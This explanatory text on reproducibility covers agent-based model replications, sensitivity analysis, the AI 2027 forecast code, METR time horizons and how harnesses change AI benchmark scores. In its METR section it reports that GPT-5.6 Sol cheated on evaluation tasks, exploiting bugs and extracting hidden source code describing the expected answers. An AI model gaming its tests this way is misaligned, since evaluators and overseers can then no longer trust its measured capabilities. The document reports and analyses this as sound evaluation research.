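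Next, Rand looked at the measures. The graduate student had added her own counters to Wilensky's program and assumed that a variable called "cc-count" recorded how often two agents cooperated. In fact, it counted the altruistic agents, those that help everyone, so she had compared a number of agents with a number of interactions. After Rand corrected this, the gap in cooperation became slightly larger.

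Wilensky and Rand report that the share of actions consistent with ethnocentrism, which had matched in the first comparison, now differed too, with a *t*-value of 6.0. But the averages and standard deviations they give for this measure (88.47% and 1.64, against 86.97% and 2.38) produce a *t*-value of about 1.6, so on those figures the two programs still matched. Readers can catch a slip like this only if authors publish the standard deviations.

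The real causes were the order of events and the unshuffled list of agents. Wilensky and Rand noticed the wrong order when they re-examined both programs. Ross Hammond, who had programmed the original, spotted the missing shuffle in a conversation with Rand. Yet Axelrod and Hammond's 2003 description already listed immigration, interaction, reproduction and death in that order, and had agents reproduce "in a random order". Replicators should check their program against the description sentence by sentence before they look for hidden assumptions.

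Wilensky and Rand's average for cooperation stayed about the same when they extended it to 100 runs, so the gap that remained after both corrections probably has a cause that nobody has found.

### Testing the test of agreement

Axelrod and Hammond had published averages and standard deviations. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues had less data to work from when they rebuilt Wah and Wellman's market model, because the original paper gave the average gains from trading as numbers and everything else as graphs, without any measure of spread.

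The article also left many choices open. It didn't give the asset's starting value or explain how to convert prices and random arrival times to whole numbers. It defined the spread as the gap between the best selling price and the best buying price, but didn't say what to record when one side of the market had no offers. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues had to work out from a graph that each trade probably counted as two transactions, one for each party. They recorded these gaps alongside the choices they made.

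Before comparing their results with the published ones, they checked the statistical test. They took two sets of results from the same program, which differed only in their random seeds, and treated the average of one set as if it were the published number. They used a *t*-test to see whether the other set differed from it. At the 5% level, a reliable test should give a false positive about 5% of the time. This one gave false positives in 17.0% to 48.8% of cases, depending on the experiment.

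One reason is that this form of the *t*-test treats the published average as exact, although it also comes from a limited number of runs. That mistake alone raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 17%. The higher rates probably arise because the runs come in groups of 100 that share the same mix of trading strategies, so they aren't fully independent.

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues solved the problem with more runs. For each experiment, Wah and Wellman had drawn 500 random mixes of strategies and simulated each one 100 times. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues drew 5,000 mixes, then picked 500 of these at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the average. They repeated this resampling 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the averages as a bootstrap confidence interval. If the original program works the same way as the new one, the published average should usually fall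 inside this interval.

When they used this method to compare their program with itself, the false alarm rate was only 4.7% to 7.8%. The method still can't establish distributional equivalence without published spreads, but it allowed a stricter comparison than the graphs alone.

### Released code that gives different results

The new program failed most of these comparisons. Its 95% intervals contained the published average gains in all three experiments with a single stock exchange, but in none of the 29 with two exchanges.

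Wah and Wellman's research group had released a simulator called MarketSim, which a 2017 paper used. To check that they were using it correctly, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues first reran eight experiments from that paper and reproduced the average gains in seven. They then ran the 32 experiments from 2016 on it, and none matched the published results.

The table shows the ordinary traders' average gains in four of the experiments. The delay is the number of time steps in the model that price information from both exchanges takes to reach those traders. The fast trader sees prices immediately.

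| Experiment | Published | Built from the article | MarketSim | Built from the article, with MarketSim's trading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 10,383 | 10,425 | 12,290 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges, no delay | 11,807 | 11,647 | 14,019 | 11,849 |
| Two exchanges, delay of 100 | 10,373 | 12,353 | 11,494 | 10,165 |
| Two exchanges, delay of 100, fast trader | 5,919 | 11,087 | 10,321 | 4,886 |

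Much of the gap came from the ambiguous trading rule, which Wah and Wellman described in only two sentences. Under this rule, a trader accepts the "current price quote" instead of waiting for a better one if the quote gives it a large enough share of its target profit. The description doesn't specify which exchange the quote comes from.

In the program that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues built from the article, traders look at prices from both exchanges and offer the quoted price. In MarketSim, they look only at their home exchange, and a buyer offers the full amount the asset is worth to it. With one exchange, both versions give the same result, because the trade happens at the quoted price anyway. With two exchanges and delayed information, MarketSim may send the order to the other exchange because of a price that is no longer available, and the buyer may then pay everything the asset is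 worth to it and gain nothing.

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues put MarketSim's rule into their own program and left everything else unchanged. The results moved much closer to the published ones, as the last column shows. But every experiment with a delay still failed the bootstrap test, so there must be at least one other difference.

The rule also affected the conclusions. In the published results, ordinary traders' gains fall from 10,383 with one exchange to 5,919 when there are two exchanges, a delay of 100 and a fast trader. In the program built from the article, the gains rise from 10,425 to 11,087. A policymaker using this experiment to judge whether splitting a market harms investors would reach opposite conclusions with the two programs.

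Judging by the numbers, the original program seems to have used something close to MarketSim's rule, but the article fits the other reading better. Wah and Wellman wrote that traders have access to prices from both exchanges, which traders would hardly need if they ignored one exchange when applying the rule. They also wrote that a certain parameter value switches the rule off, which is not true of MarketSim. So some of the published conclusions probably depend on a version of the rule that few readers of the article would have guessed.

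MarketSim also seems to contain a bug that makes it treat every order as an order to buy when it decides which exchange should receive it. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tried adding this bug to their program, but in most experiments their results then matched the published ones less closely, so the 2016 program probably didn't have it. Code released by the original authors is useful evidence, but replicators should compare its output with the published numbers before they rely on it.

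### Testing every combination of readings

Changing one reading at a time works well when a single reading causes most of the gap. If several readings might matter together, replicators can run every combination of them. Radax and Rengs (2009) did this in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a model that Joshua Epstein had published in 1998. Epstein had not replied when they contacted him, so they worked from his article.

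In Epstein's model, agents move around a 30-by-30 grid and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects. Agents die when their resources fall below zero and can reproduce when they have enough. Epstein found that cooperators can flourish even though agents have no memory and can't recognise defectors.

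The first rebuild showed the same general behaviour, but the numbers of agents fluctuated more and failed the statistical test. Radax and Rengs then listed seven points to test. Some were ambiguous in the article, such as Epstein's statement that agents start with a random age, which could apply only to the initial 100 agents or also to newborns. Others were clear in the article or shouldn't have mattered, such as the choice of random number library.

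Seven points with two options each give 2⁷ = 128 versions of the model. Radax and Rengs ran each version 30 times in each of two of Epstein's settings, one without a maximum age and one in which agents die after 100 periods, for a total of 7,680 runs. They could also measure the effect of each point by switching its option while holding the other six points constant, which gave 64 comparisons per point in each setting.

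| Option | Comparisons with a significant difference, no maximum age | Comparisons with a significant difference, maximum age of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent completes its turn before the next, or all agents complete each stage together | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Dead agents leave the grid at once, or at the end of the period | 57 | 60 |
| Agents can die during another agent's turn, or only during their own | 45 | 51 |
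| Parents give up resources for their offspring, or the offspring get them for free | 61 | 38 |
| Two ways of shuffling the order of agents | 14 | 32 |
| Newborn agents start at age one, or at a random age | 3 | 54 |

The top three options concern only the timing of events within a period, and all three often changed the results. Even the shuffling method sometimes changed them. Epstein's method swaps random pairs of agents, with half as many swaps as there are agents, so more than a third of the agents keep their old place in the order. The random number library did not affect the results.

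The last row is a check on the method. If nobody dies of old age, the starting age can't affect the number of agents. The test still found a difference in 3 of 64 comparisons, which is about what a 5% error rate would produce.

No version passed in both of Epstein's settings. Only one of the 128 versions passed in the setting without a maximum age, and it had all agents complete each stage together, although Epstein had stated that his agents act one at a time. Seven versions passed in the setting with a maximum age. All of them had agents act one at a time, and six gave newborns a random age. Radax and Rengs concluded that Epstein probably gave newborns random ages, and that the results without a maximum age depend on some assumption he hadn't stated.

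These lists of successful versions are less certain than they look. The only version that passed without a maximum age had an average of 785 cooperators, against Epstein's 779. Switching the random number library raised this average to 788, and giving newborns a starting age of one instead raised it to 787. The version failed both times, although neither change should matter in this setting. In the setting with a maximum age, at least two of the seven successful versions also failed when only the random number library changed, so their success was partly luck. Replicators should treat such a list as a set of candidates and run the versions near the threshold many more times.

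Trying many versions also makes an accidental match more likely, so one match among 128 programs is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt. It therefore makes sense to test a successful reading on other published results. The tie-breaking rule in Edmonds and Hales's replication passed such a test, because it matched the results for different costs as well as for different numbers of pairings, but none of Radax and Rengs's versions did.

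Each new option doubles the number of versions, so ten options would require 1,024 and twenty more than a million. Testing seven options one at a time requires only eight versions, including the starting one, but it can miss options that matter only in combination. For example, whether parents gave up resources made a difference in 38 of the 64 comparisons with a maximum age, so its effect depended on the other options. A sensible compromise is to test every option separately, then combine the ones that change the results with any others that affect the timing of events.

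Some ambiguities also have more than two readings, and a search can only find readings that the replicator has thought of. Radax and Rengs added in *Prospects and Pitfalls of Statistical Testing* (2010), a later version of their study, that the power of such tests depends largely on the available data. Extra runs of the new program make its average more precise, but they can't reduce the uncertainty in an original average from 30 runs.

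### Publishing the replication

Readers need to know how independent a replication was. Wilensky and Rand ask replicators to state which standard and measures they used, how much contact they had with the original authors, and whether they had read the original code or run the original program. They also ask how well replicators knew the original program's language and whether they tested settings beyond the published ones. Radax and Rengs filled in this list for their study. They had no contact with Epstein and hadn't seen the original code, but they had run a later version of his model a few times.

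Such details affect what a successful replication can show. If the replicators worked only from the article, a match is evidence that the description was good enough. If they needed the code or the authors' help, a match may still support the result, but the published description was incomplete. This second case applies to Wilensky and Rand's final version, for which they had used both.

Replicators should also publish a complete description of their own program, so that the next team doesn't have to guess the same details. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues did this in ODD format. Pseudo-code, a short, code-like summary of the program, can also help. Radax and Rengs warn that it can be as ambiguous as prose, but writing it forces authors to put events in a strict order.

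If replicators cannot match the published result, they should publish the version that came closest, how far its results differ from the original, and the interpretations of the paper they have tried. Radax and Rengs printed the results of all 128 versions. Those tables let readers see that some successful versions differed from failed ones only in the source of their random numbers.

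## Choosing parameters that no data fix, and showing how much they matter

A replicator with a complete description knows every value the original program used, but not why its author chose them. Some values were measured, either by the author or in earlier work that may apply to different conditions. Others were calibrated, so the resulting fit is not independent evidence for the model. Many are just round numbers, software defaults or whatever the budget allowed.

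An arbitrary value is acceptable if readers know about it and can see what happens at other values. In Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's model of cooperation, no measurement could determine the cost of a donation, because the model's points don't stand for anything in particular. They chose 0.1, said so, and published results for other costs, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. They gave no such information about the tie-breaking rule, which was just as arbitrary.

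Picking a value because of the result it gives is misleading. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and an evaluator gives it 100 questions under each of 20 prompts that do not affect its accuracy. By luck alone, the best of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average. An evaluator who reports only this score and its prompt is telling the truth, but anyone who repeats the test should expect 60%. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the prompt beforehand, or by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and reporting the score on another.

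### A provenance table

A provenance table lists each parameter's value, its origin, the range the author tried and the effect on the result. The example below comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, published by a team of forecasters in April 2025. The team also released a simulation that estimates when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

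The simpler of the simulation's two methods extends a trend in time horizons. The evaluation organisation METR publishes these in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models come out. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The simulation starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and calculates when the horizon will reach a threshold.

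The forecasters gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α months.

With T = 4.5 and α = 0.1, ten doublings take 29 months. They raise the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work, which was one forecaster's threshold. The last column of the table shows the formula's results when one value changes at a time. It leaves out the simulation's other adjustments, such as for AI speeding up AI research.

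| Parameter | Value | Origin | Range in the original simulation | Months to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement | None | 31 at 7.5 minutes, 28 at 30 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | Judgement, informed by METR's data | 2.5 to 9 months (80% interval) | 16 at 2.5 months, 59 at 9 months |
| Reduction per doubling | 10% | Judgement, no reason given for the figure | None | 36 at 5%, 20 at 20% |
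| Threshold | 1.5 months of work | Judgement | Varied; another forecaster's central value was 10 years | 37 at 10 years |

The table shows the weak points. The starting horizon had no range even though METR's measurement has wide error bars, but the missing range matters little here. The reduction per doubling also had no range, and halving or doubling it moves the result by seven to nine months.

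### Public code and a disputed 10%

The simulation's code was public and only about 300 lines long. In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, went through it in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found it "crazy" that the forecasters had picked 10% without explanation and had not tried other values.

As the number of doublings grows, the total time in the formula approaches T/α, which is 45 months for these values. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. When one Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

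The forecasters' December 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the model assumes that doublings get easier as AI systems improve. This is a fair objection to the nanosecond test, which combined values that nobody would believe together, but it provides no evidence for the 10% figure.

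Past data can't determine the figure either. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's measurements and found that they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite time horizon, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agree that many curves fit the data, and they base their choice on conceptual arguments. One argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Even if this is right, it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

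Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated how much easier long tasks become, without checking what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. The team used a median of 8% in its next model and said it remained highly uncertain about the shape of the curve.

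The public code did settle other questions. titotal's work exposed a bug in how the simulation calculated the speed-up from AI research, and fixing it moved the median date by about nine months. After the team addressed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, the median with Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. titotal also noticed that the code never used the curve fitted to benchmark scores in the second method's write-up; the forecasters had entered the dates by hand.

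Outsiders could also try their own values. *AI 2027* gave roughly even odds to superexponential growth, but *The practical value of flawed models* comes from a reader who had already run the code with that probability set to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the remaining dispute to disagreement over how closely a model should match past data. Running the code can't resolve that disagreement, but the forecasters could have shown how the date changes with the reduction. They varied the reduction in a June 2025 update.

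### Why changing one parameter at a time is not enough

Sensitivity analysis means varying parameters to see how much the result depends on them. The simplest method changes one parameter at a time and keeps the rest at their usual values, as in the table above. This takes little computation and is easy to read, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on another. In the AI 2027 formula, raising the threshold from 1.5 months to 10 years adds 8 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, but 28 months if all doublings take equally long.

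When an evaluation compares two systems, an interaction can reverse the ranking. The scores below are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks that systems A and B each solve.

| Invented example | Limit of 2,000 tokens | Limit of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A 62, B 58 | A 64, B 60 |
| Prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | A 63, B 59 | A 66, B 74 |

An evaluator who starts in the top left cell and changes one setting at a time finds that A leads by 4 points in every test. B leads only when step-by-step reasoning is combined with a high token limit, and then by 8 points. One possible reason is that B reasons at length and needs both the instruction to do so and enough tokens to finish.

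Variance-based analysis covers all combinations and measures how much of the variation in the result comes from each parameter. The first-order index of parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here Y is the result, and E[Y|Xᵢ] is its average over all the other parameters with Xᵢ held fixed. The index is high if that average changes a lot as Xᵢ changes.

In the invented grid, let Y be A's lead over B. Its four values are 4, 4, 4 and −8, with an average of 1 and a variance of 27. A's average lead is 4 with the plain prompt and −2 with the step-by-step prompt. The variance of these two averages is 9, so the prompt's first-order index is 9/27, or one third. The token limit's index is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the prompt and the token limit. The total-effect index adds a parameter's interactions to its own effect, and is two thirds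 for both the prompt and the token limit.

The indices depend on the values the evaluator chose to test. If the grid had no column for 16,000 tokens, A's lead would never vary. The usual calculation also treats the parameters as independent, an assumption the forecasters disputed for the starting horizon and the doubling time. A high index doesn't mean the ranking changes. If A's lead varied between 10 and 30 points, one setting could account for all the variation without ever putting B ahead. A report that ranks systems should also state how often the order reversed.

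### Settings in an AI evaluation

Most AI evaluations have the same few parameters. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. The prompt template is the fixed text around each question, and it may include worked examples that show the model what a good answer looks like. Token and time limits can cut a model off before it has finished. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each of the model's internal numbers. Lower precision lets a model run on cheaper hardware but can change its answers.

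The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. If a system solves a task 30% of the time, an evaluation could correctly report a success rate of 30% for a single attempt or 83% for at least one success in five independent attempts.

Sometimes the purpose of the evaluation determines a parameter's value. If a hospital plans to run a model at low precision, evaluators should test it at that precision. But often several values are equally reasonable. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested how much such choices affect the ranking of models. They compared three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five alignment-related benchmarks, using just under 300 questions from each.

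They varied four settings: the prompt template (four versions), the temperature (three values), the number of worked examples (0, 3 or 5) and the scoring method. A program either extracted the choice from the model's written answer or compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options. The second method worked only at a temperature of zero and was the only one available for CrowS-Pairs. This left 48 configurations for each of the four other benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs, or 612 results across the three models.

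For each pair of models, Li and colleagues calculated the share of configurations in which the model that usually lost came out ahead. The maximum is 50%, where each model wins half the time. The table gives the share for the least stable pair on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | All settings | Written answers only | Most standard settings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 36.1% | 40.7% |
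| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 25.0% | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate | 35.4% | 36.1% | 44.4% |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 36.1% | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | Not available | 0.0% |

An evaluator could rank the three models on XSTest in any of the six possible orders by choosing the settings. Five orders were still possible when the highest temperature was excluded.

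The "written answers only" column matters because the two scoring methods measure slightly different things. Part of the instability on TruthfulQA and BBQ came from switching between them. With probability scoring alone, the ranking on TruthfulQA was the same in all 12 configurations. The last column leaves out the highest temperature and the step-by-step reasoning template, which Li and colleagues considered less standard on these benchmarks. The rankings still reversed on every benchmark except CrowS-Pairs.

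Interactions between settings accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation in the written-answer scores, so testing one setting at a time would have left much of that variation unexplained.

Numerical precision usually mattered less. The main tests stored the models' numbers in 4 bits. When Li and colleagues repeated a small part of the grid with 16 bits, the median score changed by 1.7 percentage points and the order stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. However, one score changed by 20.7 points.

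They also ran Qwen through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages score different things under the same benchmark name, so the gaps don't show the effect of any single setting.

Li and colleagues fixed the settings, the rules for combining them and the measure in advance, and recorded them in a dated version of the code. They disclose that they chose which model pairs to highlight after seeing the results. One weakness of their measure is that it counts a lead of any size, so a difference of one question can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

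The study also covers only three models of similar size, one fixed set of questions per benchmark and a hand-picked list of settings. It can't show how often rankings reverse among the largest models or on tasks where an AI system takes actions. For these three models, it does show that a ranking such as "A is safer than B" can depend on the settings as much as on the models.

### Choices made after the run

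Even when every answer is already on file, the analysis can change the result. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which makes its time horizons a good example. To calculate a horizon, METR gives a model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve assumes that the chance of success on a task is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

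Until March 2026, the calculation also included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the penalty a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note then tests other choices, mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is about 12 hours after the correction.

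| METR's choice | Alternative | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The curve above, with a separate slope for each model | Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| All tasks | Only tasks that are not public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Task lengths treated as exact | Statistical correction for errors in task lengths | 36% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
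| Full length for the longest tasks | No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Less weight for each task in a large group of similar ones | Equal weight for all tasks | Less than 10% |

The task lengths need their own entry in a provenance table. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. According to METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the longest tasks are the most likely to be too high, which makes the strongest models look better than they are.

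The shape of the fitted curve can lower a model's 50% horizon when its record improves. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An occasional failure on an easy task makes the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct this.

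Data can help with this choice. METR removed groups of similar tasks, fitted each kind of curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted results on the removed tasks. A curve with the same slope for all models predicted them best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

Most of these alternatives lower the estimate, but the results generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in either direction. Those intervals reflect which tasks happen to be in the set, which METR considers a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. In a separate note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

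How evaluators treat cheating can matter far more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
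|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows use the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, so the 11.3-hour estimate didn't depend on a rule chosen after seeing the results. But it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it widens the interval greatly because it removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

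METR published all three estimates and considers none of them robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also believes that the amount of cheating can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so the same model might have cheated less under different instructions.

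## How the harness changes an AI system's score

Changing the harness had no measurable effect on the score in some experiments, but in others it changed the same model's score by more than 30 percentage points. A harness supplies instructions, among other things, and METR suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol might have cheated less under different instructions.

### One task from start to end

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from twelve Python projects. In each task, a model has to fix a problem reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI no longer uses the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI labels it "Flawed", but many of the experiments below used it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains how the organisation runs a task.

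The runner first starts a container, an isolated Linux system that holds the project as it was before the fix. It blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history, because that history contains the human solution.

The scaffold then gives the model a prompt containing the bug report, the available tools, the token budget and an instruction not to change the project's tests. Without this instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and fail because the grading tests still use the old name.

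The model has a command line, a file editor and a tool that applies changes to files. It takes one action each turn, and the scaffold returns the output and a reminder of the remaining budget. The model rereads the whole conversation each turn, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

An attempt ends when the model submits its work or exceeds the budget of 2 million new tokens or 20 million reread tokens. If it exceeds the budget, it has to submit the files as they stand. The runner then applies the project's tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.

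| Step | What someone has to decide | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting tasks | Which tasks run reliably enough to include | Runner |
| Preparing the environment | Software versions, files, internet access | Runner |
| Putting the task to the model | Instructions, examples, descriptions of tools | Scaffold |
| Acting | Which tools exist, how the model calls them, how much output it sees | Scaffold |
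| Remembering | What to keep when the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once | Scaffold |
| Retrying | Whether to repeat a failed request to the model's server | Runner |
| Recovering | Whether to repeat or correct a failed action | Scaffold |
| Stopping | The overall budget | Runner |
| Submitting | When the work counts as finished | Scaffold, often with the model |
| Extracting and grading | Where to find the answer and what counts as correct | Runner |

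The division between runner and scaffold is less clear in practice. A simple question-and-answer test has no scaffold, so the runner supplies the prompt. Some scaffolds retry server requests themselves.

It is easy to overlook which tasks were run and how the answers were checked. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its systems, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. In a coding task the answer is the changed code, but in a question-and-answer test the runner has to find the answer in the model's text, usually with a search pattern. Tests of code can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists faults in the original SWE-bench, the larger set from which the 500 tasks come. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and others could fail because of the operating system or the Python version.

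*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, divides a harness's role into three procedures. One selects what the model sees, another carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and the third ends the attempt. The study keeps the tasks, model version, servers, time limit and random seeds the same, but runs each harness as its makers released it, with its own prompts, tools and retry rules. A difference in scores therefore reflects the whole harness and can't be traced to one component. The same is true of most of the experiments below.

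### When the scaffold does the model's work

A scaffold can take over so many decisions that the model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this when they audited the benchmark ComtradeBench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). The agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean list.

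In the standard setup, the scaffold did all of this. The models Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader did not reveal the problem because it checked the form of the submission without comparing the records with the true ones, so a list of invented records received the same score as the correct list.

Zhang and colleagues then let the model make the decisions and graded the records against the truth. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were necessary. With the original scaffold, even the corrected grader gave every model the same score, because the scaffold submitted the same records each time. The zeros may overstate the difference in judgement, since the weakest models also had trouble simply writing out the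 full list.

Zhang and colleagues compared the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose grader checks outcomes. The choice of scaffold shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of models.

### From prompt formats to agent scaffolds

Before models acted as agents, the prompt was the main source of trouble in evaluating them. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) drew on three years of work on the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which is mainly a runner despite its name.

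"Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models" reports scores for several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize, in two common formats. In the first, the model's answer is the option whose wording it assigns the highest probability. In the second, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model's answer is the letter it assigns the highest probability. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first format and 72.4% in the second. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

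A model's score could drop even if the model had the relevant knowledge. On an easier set of questions, GPT-NeoX-20B's score fell from 72.4% to 26.5% with the lettered format, which Biderman and colleagues attribute to the model's failure to follow that format. They write that if everyone had used lettered answers at the time, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data were worthless.

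Prompt wording now matters less for capable models on simple tests. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was no more than the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. Li and colleagues' reversed rankings showed that small models can still be sensitive to prompt wording.

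The harness choices that matter more now concern tools, memory and when a run stops. Biderman and colleagues concentrated on multiple-choice tests, so their figures don't measure the size of these newer effects. They recommend publishing the evaluation code and the exact prompts, and reading the model's answers before trusting the score. This advice also applies to agents.

### Large and small effects on coding tasks

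According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In its post, Epoch AI doesn't name the scaffolds behind these figures, say how many runs it compared, or give a margin of error. Because the figures are maximums, they don't show how much a typical switch changes the score.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), Epoch AI's earlier review of the benchmark, gives more detail, but for older models. It reports that GPT-4o solved 23% of tasks with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek R1-0528 reached 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless. Different teams produced the two DeepSeek scores, so the scaffold may not be the only thing that changed.

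*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a study of training, but it includes a controlled comparison of harnesses. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on attempts made through four harnesses to learn whether the training taught general skill or only familiarity with those harnesses. Six versions of the model, including the untrained one, then tried all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified twice with each harness, for a total of 24,000 attempts. The same hidden tests were used to grade every attempt.

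The solve rate, averaged over the six versions, was 2.14% with the Aider harness and 9.27% with OpenHands. The versions differed much less from one another, with averages over the four harnesses ranging from 5.55% to 6.46%. The two main training methods added an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points to the starting model's score, and neither produced a significant gain on a fifth harness not used in training.

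So a team that trained its model and changed its harness at the same time could easily credit the training with an improvement that came from the harness. Le and colleagues also found that switching to a different harness changed the model's mix of searching, editing and testing far more than replacing the original model with one of its trained versions in the same harness.

They caution that their model solved few tasks with any harness, and that the result may not apply to stronger agents. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a reason to take this warning seriously. In the published scores it collected on the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with different scaffolds. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it combines two models.

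METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear difference in time horizon between commercial coding tools and the harnesses METR normally uses. Those harnesses are ReAct, a plain loop of action and result, and Triframe, in which additional copies of the model suggest and rate possible actions. The two direct comparisons ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Sceptics had expected the commercial tools to give longer time horizons because developers have spent far more effort on them.

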